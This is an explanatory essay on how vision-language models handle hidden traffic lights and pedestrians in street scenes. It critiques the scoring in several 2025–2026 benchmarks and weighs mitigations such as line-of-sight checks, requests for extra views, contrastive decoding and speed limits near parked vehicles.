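*Semantic Misalignment in Vision-Language Models under Perceptual Degradation*, a January 2026 study, shows how much a score depends on its answer key. It used photographs from Cityscapes, a collection of urban street scenes, and damaged them with blur, darkness or a randomly placed black rectangle that covered about 8%, 15% or 25% of the image.

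The study tested three models. SigLIP, like CLIP, only matches images with text, so both ranked a list of possible objects and the top few counted as their answer. Only Qwen2-VL wrote descriptions. The hallucination rate is the average over all images of

(number of named objects that are absent from the scene) / (number of named objects)

The omission rate is the share of images for which the model failed to name at least one safety-critical object in the scene, such as a pedestrian or a traffic sign. For the third measure, the model had to say whether it was safe to proceed, and the failure rate is the share of replies that didn't match a reference answer.

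| | No rectangle | 8% covered | 15% covered | 25% covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination, CLIP | 0.17 | 0.11 | 0.09 | 0.12 |
| Hallucination, SigLIP | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.06 |
| Hallucination, Qwen2-VL | 0.12 | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.09 |
| Omission, CLIP | 0.94 | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| Omission, SigLIP | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0.84 | 0.78 |
| Omission, Qwen2-VL | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.84 | 0.78 |
| Safety failure, CLIP | 0.58 | 0.46 | 0.42 | 0.32 |
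| Safety failure, SigLIP | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Safety failure, Qwen2-VL | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.98 |

The hallucination rate fell for all three models at every size of rectangle. Taken at face value, this would mean that hiding part of a street makes models invent less. (Blur mostly had the opposite effect, raising Qwen2-VL's rate to as much as 0.20.)

That reading is unsafe because the key lists the objects in the original photograph, including those behind the rectangle. Suppose the photograph contains a car, a traffic light and a pedestrian, and the rectangle covers the pedestrian. A model that names all three gets a perfect score, although it can't have seen the pedestrian and has made the kind of lucky guess that an occlusion test should catch. A model that names only the car and the light has described the picture correctly, but the study counts it as having omitted a safety-critical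 object.

Lucky guesses may not have caused the fall. Qwen2-VL may have named fewer things, which would fit its higher omission rates. The CLIP and SigLIP results are harder to explain, because these models omitted fewer critical objects when part of the scene was covered. Perhaps the rectangle made them rank common street objects higher, and those objects were often on the list. The published averages can't confirm either explanation. Sorting the named objects into three groups (visible in the damaged image, present but hidden, or absent) would have shown how many of the hits were guesses.

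The safety scores have a different problem because they count non-committal answers as failures. Qwen2-VL failed on 98–100% of the images, but the scoring program could find a yes or no in only 4% of its replies to the undamaged photographs and 22% of its replies to the most heavily covered ones. Its failure rate therefore mostly reflects replies that didn't commit to an answer. *Semantic Misalignment in Vision-Language Models under Perceptual Degradation* acknowledges this but still treats uncertainty as a failure, because an autonomous system needs a judgement it can act on. That is reasonable for a system that has to choose between braking and driving on, but it is a poor test of whether a model knows what it can't see, since "I can't tell, because something blocks the road ahead" scores the same as a false "yes".

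The study does not state how many photographs it used. All but one of its 70 omission rates, safety rates and shares of readable replies are multiples of 0.02, which suggests about 50 images. With that many, CLIP's omission rates of 0.94 and 0.80 would have overlapping Wilson intervals of roughly 84–98% and 67–89%. Hallucination fell in all nine comparisons, but these presumably used the same photographs, so they are not nine independent confirmations.

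### Blind baselines

A model may also do well on visible items without using the image, if the wording gives the answer away. The usual check is the blind baseline, the model's accuracy without the image, which DriveBench measured by using black images. If the model has to choose a colour, this accuracy should be about a third on a balanced set of red, yellow and green lights.

If a model that hasn't been trained on the questions scores low without the video, that doesn't prove the text gives nothing away. *Reducing Text Bias in Synthetically Generated MCQAs for VLMs in Autonomous Driving* (Kulgod, Ye and colleagues, 2026) started with four-option questions about what a particular road user was doing in ten-second overhead videos of traffic. Gemini 2.5 worded the correct answers and wrote the wrong ones. Without the video, Gemini 2.5 Pro chose correctly 38.1% of the time and Qwen2-VL 7B 29.6%,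 against 25% for guessing, so the text seemed to give away only a little.

The researchers then fine-tuned the 2-billion-parameter version of Qwen2-VL on these questions. It scored 93.8% with the video. When they replaced the video with zeros, it still scored 91.9% on a subset of the questions, 66.9 points above chance. The model had learned to tell Gemini's correct answers from its wrong ones by their wording, even though a manual check had found no obvious giveaways.

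To fix this, Kulgod and colleagues stopped writing wrong options and instead took them from the correct answers to other questions, changing only the name of the road user, so that right and wrong options had the same origin. After fine-tuning on the new version, the blind score on the same kind of question was 27.9%, 2.9 points above chance. Accuracy with the video fell to 75.7%, but it was now a much better measure of what the model had seen. Training more of the network and withholding the options from some questions early in training brought accuracy back up to 92.1%, with a blind score of 29.9%.

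Both blind scores come from questions without the option "agent not visible". When that option was available and the video was blank, the model fine-tuned on the new questions chose it almost every time, so it scored 100% where the option was correct and 0.2% where it wasn't. "Agent not visible" was the most accurate answer available even where it was marked wrong, because a blank video shows nothing. A blind baseline for the signal test should therefore count abstentions separately from wrong colours. The experiment covers one small model and one task, so the size of the leak may differ in other tests.

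The blind run can also help explain why a model names a colour for a hidden light. If the model answers "green" as often with no image as with the bus in view, the wording of the question alone may be enough to produce the answer. If it abstains without an image but answers "green" when shown the street and the bus, something in the scene is prompting the colour, as expected in an occlusion trap. The two runs should use the same wording and reply format.

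### Separate scores for reports and decisions

A model may call a hidden light green but still recommend braking because there is a queue ahead. Another may correctly say that it can't see the lamps but then recommend driving on. Scoring only the decision would favour the first model, scoring only the report would favour the second, and averaging the two scores could make the models look equally good.

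Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Drive-P2D*, tested these abilities separately with 6,650 questions about photographs from a car's front camera. One task is to identify the state of a given object, another to choose the car's best action, and a third to judge whether particular actions would be safe.

| Correct (%) | State of an object | Best action | Safety of an action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 74.4 | 49.5 | 55.1 |
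| GPT-4.1 | 73.7 | 57.0 | 51.9 |
| Qwen 72B | 68.2 | 54.7 | 38.2 |
| LLaVA 72B | 66.7 | 51.6 | 34.9 |
| Gemma 27B | 63.6 | 50.4 | 31.7 |

Gemini was the best of the 11 models at reading states, but four other models in the table chose the best action more often. Because the tasks differ in difficulty, changes in a model's rank are more informative than differences between its scores. These changes show that a tester can't infer how well a model makes decisions from how well it reports states.

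Tang and colleagues also calculated how strongly the task scores correlated within a model. Most correlations were between −0.2 and 0.2, which they interpret as a sign that better perception doesn't reliably lead to better decisions. The correlations might also be weak because the object in the state question was often not the one that mattered for the decision.

The leading models scored better on decisions in high-risk scenes than in the full set. The researchers suggest that large models retain the important signs of danger. A simpler possibility is that slowing down is more often correct in dangerous scenes. As with colours in the opening problem, a generally cautious model would then score well there whether or not it had read the signal.

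The benchmark reveals little about occlusion itself because it uses single images, which Tang and colleagues name as a limit on testing it. But its separation of tasks is easy to apply to a hidden signal. The four rates above are used to score the report. The decision is correct if it is safe under every colour the image leaves possible, so "slow down and be ready to stop" is correct when a bus hides the lamps, and "continue at this speed" is wrong even if the light turns out to have been green.

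## What reduces the error in use

If a bus covers a signal's lamps, no change to the model can recover their colour from that image. A system can still detect that the lamps are covered, look for more evidence, avoid reporting an expected colour as an observed one, and act safely when the colour is unknown. The easiest measure is a prompt that allows the model to abstain. This helped most models in TRAPSBench, but it works only if the model detects that something is missing.

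### Checking the line of sight

A car can look for an occluder without relying on the VLM if it has a map of signal positions and a sensor that measures distance, such as a laser scanner. From the map, it works out the direction of the lamps and their distance d from the camera. The sensor gives r, the distance to the nearest surface in that direction. Something blocks the view if

r < d − m

where m is a margin for measurement error. With the signal 15 m away and the side of the bus 6 m away, the result is clear. The system can then record the colour as "not visible" and ask the VLM only about indirect evidence. This takes the decision to abstain away from the model. It could therefore help with models like those in Zhang and colleagues' rendered rooms, which often gave the position of an object that was out of view.

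The check needs an accurate direction. At 15 m, a heading error of 1 degree moves the line of sight by 26 cm, nearly the width of a 30 cm lamp. At 50 m, the same error moves it by 87 cm, and the check may test the sky beside the signal. Maps can also lack temporary signals at roadworks. A roof scanner may have a clear view over a van that blocks a lower camera, so the system has to calculate what is visible from the camera's position. Even with a clear line of sight, glare or a dirty lens can make the lamp unreadable.

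Pedestrians have no mapped position, so for them distance measurements can only show which parts of the street are out of view. That still helps in choosing a speed.

### Getting another view

A second camera, a later frame or a step to one side can reveal a hidden lamp. *ProactiveBench* (De Min, Roy and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models ask for this kind of help. In the most relevant of its seven tasks, the model has to name an object hidden behind blocks. It can pick one of four names, abstain, or ask the user to move the blocks to the left or right. If it asks, it gets a new image with the blocks moved. If it abstains or picks a wrong name, the attempt ends in failure.

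The 22 models succeeded 8.2% of the time on average, compared with 98.3% when the object was in full view. Fifteen of them, including GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.2, scored zero. The scores are low partly because the researchers removed questions that models guessed correctly at least a quarter of the time at first sight. A zero also doesn't show that a model invented answers, because the scoring counts "I do not know" as a failure. GPT-5.2 almost never asked for the blocks to be moved, but some or all of its failures may have been abstentions.

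A model that often asks for help has not necessarily detected an occlusion. The researchers replaced the useful requests with irrelevant ones, such as rewinding the video when the picture was a sketch. Three models that rarely asked for help chose the irrelevant requests even less often than the useful ones. But a version of LLaVA-NeXT chose the irrelevant requests 49% of the time, compared with 37% for the useful ones, apparently because it selected almost any option over abstaining.

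Hints helped only a little. When the prompt pointed out, for example, that moving the blocks might reveal the object, average accuracy over the seven tasks rose by 8.3 points to 25.8%. In 16% of cases, the models kept asking until they ran out of turns.

Training worked better. De Min and colleagues gave a model 1 point for the correct name, r points for a useful request and nothing for any other reply. Asking therefore scores higher on average when the chance of guessing right is below r. If a hidden light is green 55% of the time, a model trained this way should guess when r is 0.5 and ask when r is 0.75. When r is 1, asking never scores lower than guessing.

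The results roughly followed this pattern. Qwen2.5-VL-3B's average accuracy rose from 11.0% to 37.4% with r at 0.5 and to 38.6% with r at 0.75. With r at 1, the model made about 15 requests per question and rarely answered correctly. But the training used only sketches and cropped photographs, and little of the benefit carried over to the hidden objects. Accuracy on those rose from zero to 11.4% and 13.6%, although the model named every object correctly when it was in full view.

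On a street, the request also has to be safe. A driver can't move a bus that blocks the view, and a blind pedestrian shouldn't step sideways into the road for a better picture. "Wait until the bus has gone" is usually the best request.

Earlier frames may show the lamp before the bus blocked it, but this evidence goes out of date. If green lasts 30 seconds and the lamp was last visible at a random moment during green, the chance that green has ended t seconds later is t/30, or 10% after three seconds. The model can then correctly report that the lamp was green three seconds ago, but it can only infer that the lamp is still green.

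### Generated views

Some robot models generate the missing view themselves. In *LIBERO-Occ*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) took simulated tasks in which a robot arm moves household objects and placed other objects in front of the ones that mattered. All 2,000 resulting tasks could still be completed. Their own model first generates an image of what a camera on the robot's wrist would see, then chooses its movements using both the real and generated images.

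| Tasks completed with objects hidden (%) | All tasks | Longer tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Best existing model, main camera only | 57.1 | 21.2 |
| New model, main camera and generated view | 65.1 | 25.0 |
| New model, main camera and real wrist view | 74.0 | 40.0 |

The gain was about 8 points with the generated view and about 17 with the real one. On the longer tasks, the generated view provided only about a fifth of the gain that the real one did.

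These gains don't mean that the generated view contained new facts about the scene. The model draws it from the main image and the instruction, so if s is the hidden state, e the evidence the model already has and g the generated view, then

P(s | e, g) = P(s | e)

A drawing can make existing information easier to use. If the rim of a bowl is visible behind a box, drawing the whole bowl may help the arm find it. The simulated scenes came from ten templates per group of tasks, and objects' starting positions varied only slightly, so what the model had learned about their usual positions was probably reliable. Li and colleagues excluded targets that were almost completely invisible. They acknowledge that the learned prior limits the generated view, which may be inaccurate when the main image contains little evidence.

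When a signal's lamps are completely covered, a generated view can only repeat the prior, but a later stage might treat it as the view from a second camera. Suppose that green has a probability of 55%, the model draws a green lamp, and the next program treats the image as 99% reliable. By Bayes' rule, the probability of green rises to over 99%, although the image adds no information because, unlike a real camera's image, it doesn't depend on which lamp is lit. Any generated image should therefore carry a label that later stages can't ignore, and no stage should count it as an observation.

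### Subtracting the answer given without the image

Another approach is to weaken the prior while the model writes. Ren, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *NoLan*, run the model twice for each word, once with the image and the question and once with the question alone. Each run gives every candidate word a score, called a logit, which the model normally converts into a probability. If l_m is the score with the image and l_u the score without it, the new score is

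l = l_m + α(l_m − l_u)

The method favours words that the image makes more likely. In the simpler version, α is 1. In the other version, α is larger when the two sets of probabilities are similar, because the researchers found them more similar when the model had hallucinated.

The tests of the method mainly used yes-or-no questions about whether an object was in a photograph, with LLaVA-1.5, InstructBLIP and Qwen-VL, all from 2023. Accuracy rose by up to 8.4 points. On one set of photographs, the published figures imply that LLaVA-1.5 wrongly reported about 2% of absent objects as present, down from about 6%. It also did better on a small set of questions about colour. None of the benchmarks was designed to test hidden states, so these gains don't show that the method would prevent a model from naming the colour of a covered lamp.

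It could even make that error more likely. When α is 1, each word's new probability is proportional to the square of its probability with the image, divided by its probability without the image. The table applies this formula to hypothetical probabilities for three possible replies about a hidden light.

| Reply (%) | With image | Without image, case A | New result, case A | Without image, case B | New result, case B |
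|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green | 60 | 75 | 39 | 40 | 77 |
| Red | 25 | 20 | 25 | 40 | 13 |
| Hidden | 15 | 5 | 36 | 20 | 10 |

In case A, the expectation of green comes from the wording of the question, and the method weakens it as intended. In case B, which is closer to an occlusion trap, the expectation comes from the visible street. Because the street is part of the image, the method treats its influence as visual evidence and makes "green" even more likely. To weaken that expectation, the comparison image would have to keep the street and remove only the lamps, but the original image already shows the street without the lamps because the bus hides them.

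Ren and colleagues also report that the method narrows the spread of probabilities, which they take as a sign of greater confidence and better calibration. But a model that is more certain about a colour it can't see is worse calibrated unless it is also right more often.

Their case that language priors cause most hallucinations is also weaker than it looks. They found that LLaVA-1.5's vision encoder could detect whether the object was present with 83% accuracy on questions the model had answered wrongly. But the precision and recall they report imply that the object was present in about 82% of those cases, so always answering "present" would have been nearly as accurate, and most of the errors were objects the model overlooked rather than invented.

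Researchers dispute whether methods of this kind reduce hallucination at all. *The Mirage of Performance Gains* (2025) calls the gains of earlier methods on the same yes-or-no benchmark highly misleading. *Rethinking the Effectiveness of Contrastive Decoding in Mitigating Hallucinations in MLLMs* (2026) concludes that such gains reflect "a change in decoding behaviour", and calls for comparisons with greedy decoding, in which the model always picks the likeliest word. The main baseline in *NoLan* draws words at random according to their probabilities, so a model that gives "no" a 70% probability says "yes" 30% of the time. If the run without the image favours neither answer, the method with α at 1 raises "no" to 84%, which improves the score if "no" is correct. Greedy decoding would choose "no" every time without any subtraction, so part of the reported gain may come from less random answers.

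### Comparing several answers

A system can also ask the same question several times and keep only what the answers share. *BetterCheck* (Mahawatta Dona, Cabrero-Daniel and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 500 street images from Waymo's public driving data. GPT-4o, LLaVA and MiniCPM-V each described every image three times in short sentences, such as "There are cars." Each model then judged whether its own captions supported its sentences. People provided the correct labels by comparing the sentences with the images.

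The check had little effect on accuracy. About 86% of LLaVA's sentences were correct before it and 89% of those that passed were correct. The published rates suggest that 75% of LLaVA's wrong sentences got through, as did 59% of GPT-4o's, while the check rejected 11% and 9% of their correct ones. GPT-4o's figure is based on few errors because over 99% of its sentences were correct to begin with. (The results given for MiniCPM-V's check are the same as those for a different comparison, which may be a mistake in the paper.)

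LLaVA's errors suggest why agreement between captions is a poor way to filter out mistakes. Mahawatta Dona and colleagues observed that LLaVA reported fire hydrants and parking meters almost everywhere. If a model tends to report a parking meter on every kerb, it will probably mention one in all three captions, so the captions will agree even where there is none.

When a lamp is hidden, agreement among a model's repeated replies is not evidence of the lamp's colour. Suppose a model says "green" 95% of the time when shown a street where a bus hides the traffic light. Three separate replies will all be "green" about 86% of the time, whether the light is green or red, because the image is the same in both cases. By contrast, if three people each had a separate, clear view of the light, were right 80% of the time whether or not it was green, and made independent errors, three reports of "green"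 would multiply the odds of green by 4³ = 64.

Using different models may help if their priors differ. *BetterCheck* tests which objects are present, so it doesn't measure how often models agree on an invented state. The check also only removes sentences, so it can't add a pedestrian that every caption left out. LLaVA failed to mention about 44% of the road users and other traffic objects in the labelled data.

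### Keeping several possibilities

A system can keep a list of possible answers instead of looking for one agreed answer. Fan, Zhao and colleagues (2025) do this in *Reasoning-Driven Amodal Completion* for image generators that redraw partly hidden objects. GPT-4o proposes several descriptions of the whole object and gives each a weight, and the weights add up to 1. For a horse whose upper body is visible, the descriptions include stepping forward, grazing and standing still.

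Variety usually comes from running the generator again from a different random starting point. In the horse example, this changed the texture but not the pose. Across 100 images with five versions each, the separate descriptions raised a measure of difference in meaning by about 46%, though from a low base (0.030 to 0.043).

This addresses a weakness, because a single completed picture doesn't show that others were possible. But when the system runs automatically, it picks the description with the highest weight, and the uncertainty is lost again. The descriptions also leave out the occluder so that the generator doesn't draw it. That is sensible for image editing, but a traffic system that did the same would lose its record that part of the object was hidden.

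Fan and colleagues had people judge whether the results were complete and plausible, and their method received 72% of the votes against three others. They didn't test whether a description with a weight of 0.7 was true 70% of the time. A short list may also leave out something unlikely but serious. If GPT-4o listed three things that might be behind a van, it might omit a running child with a probability of one in a thousand. For safety, the designer should supply the list of states ("red, yellow, green" or "somebody there, nobody there"), and the program that chooses the action should receive the whole list.

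### When to wait

That program doesn't need to know the hidden state. Let p be the chance that going ahead causes harm, H the cost of the harm and W the cost of waiting. Going ahead costs pH on average and waiting costs W, so waiting is better when

pH > W, or p > W/H

If the harm is 10,000 times as bad as the wait, going is worthwhile only when the system is more than 99.99% sure that it is safe. "95% likely clear" leaves a 5% chance of harm, which is 500 times the acceptable limit of 1 in 10,000.

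With the earlier figures, a covered signal is red or yellow 45% of the time. Even if only one in 50 cars that entered on those colours caused a crash, p would be 0.9%, or 90 times the threshold. The rule also explains why weak evidence can justify stopping but not going. Brake lights ahead are enough reason to slow down, but an empty side street, which raised the probability of green to 72% in the earlier example, is far too weak to justify "go".

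A system can't safely use this threshold unless someone has checked the model's probabilities at that level, and a VLM's stated confidence of "99.99%" doesn't replace that check. To show with 95% confidence that a model's "clear" is wrong less than once in 10,000 times, a tester would need about 30,000 independent cases without an error.

The rule assumes that waiting is safe and will eventually help. If stopping has probability q of causing an equally serious harm, such as a collision from behind, waiting is better only when p − q > W/H. If the bus has broken down in front of the signal, waiting longer may reveal nothing. The car should then move slowly to where it can see the lamps, if it can do so without entering the junction, or hand the decision to a person.

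### Driving past hidden space

A parked van creates the same problem at every gap in a row, and a car can't stop at all of them. A planner, the program that chooses the car's path and speed, can instead assume that somebody is standing just out of view and may step out. It then limits the speed v so that the car can stop in time:

v·t + v²/(2a) ≤ x

Here t is the reaction time, a is the braking rate and x is the distance available when the person comes into view. In the earlier example of a person 1 m past a van, the limit was about 20 km/h, and driving a metre farther from the parked row raises it to about 25 km/h. The limit doesn't depend on a guess about whether someone is there, so an invented "nobody there" from the VLM can't raise it.

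The method depends on what the planner assumes about the hidden person. If someone could run out at any speed from any point beside the bumper, the car could never safely move. The planner therefore has to assume limits, such as a maximum running speed and a minimum distance from the van, and it doesn't protect a child who runs faster or comes out closer to the van. The caution that Luo and colleagues' retrained driving models learned near parked vehicles is a simpler version of this method.

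Slowing from 30 to 20 km/h adds 6 seconds per 100 m of parked cars, or a minute per kilometre. Forty years of life contain about 200 million periods of 6 seconds, so on a crude count of one passenger's time, slowing down over 100 m is worthwhile if it prevents more than one death in 200 million such passes. This count leaves out delays to the traffic behind, risky overtaking and rear-end collisions after needless braking. Excessive caution can also make people switch the system off, which removes whatever protection it gave. Designers can reduce these problems by making the car slow down early and gently, and move away from the parked row where the lane allows.
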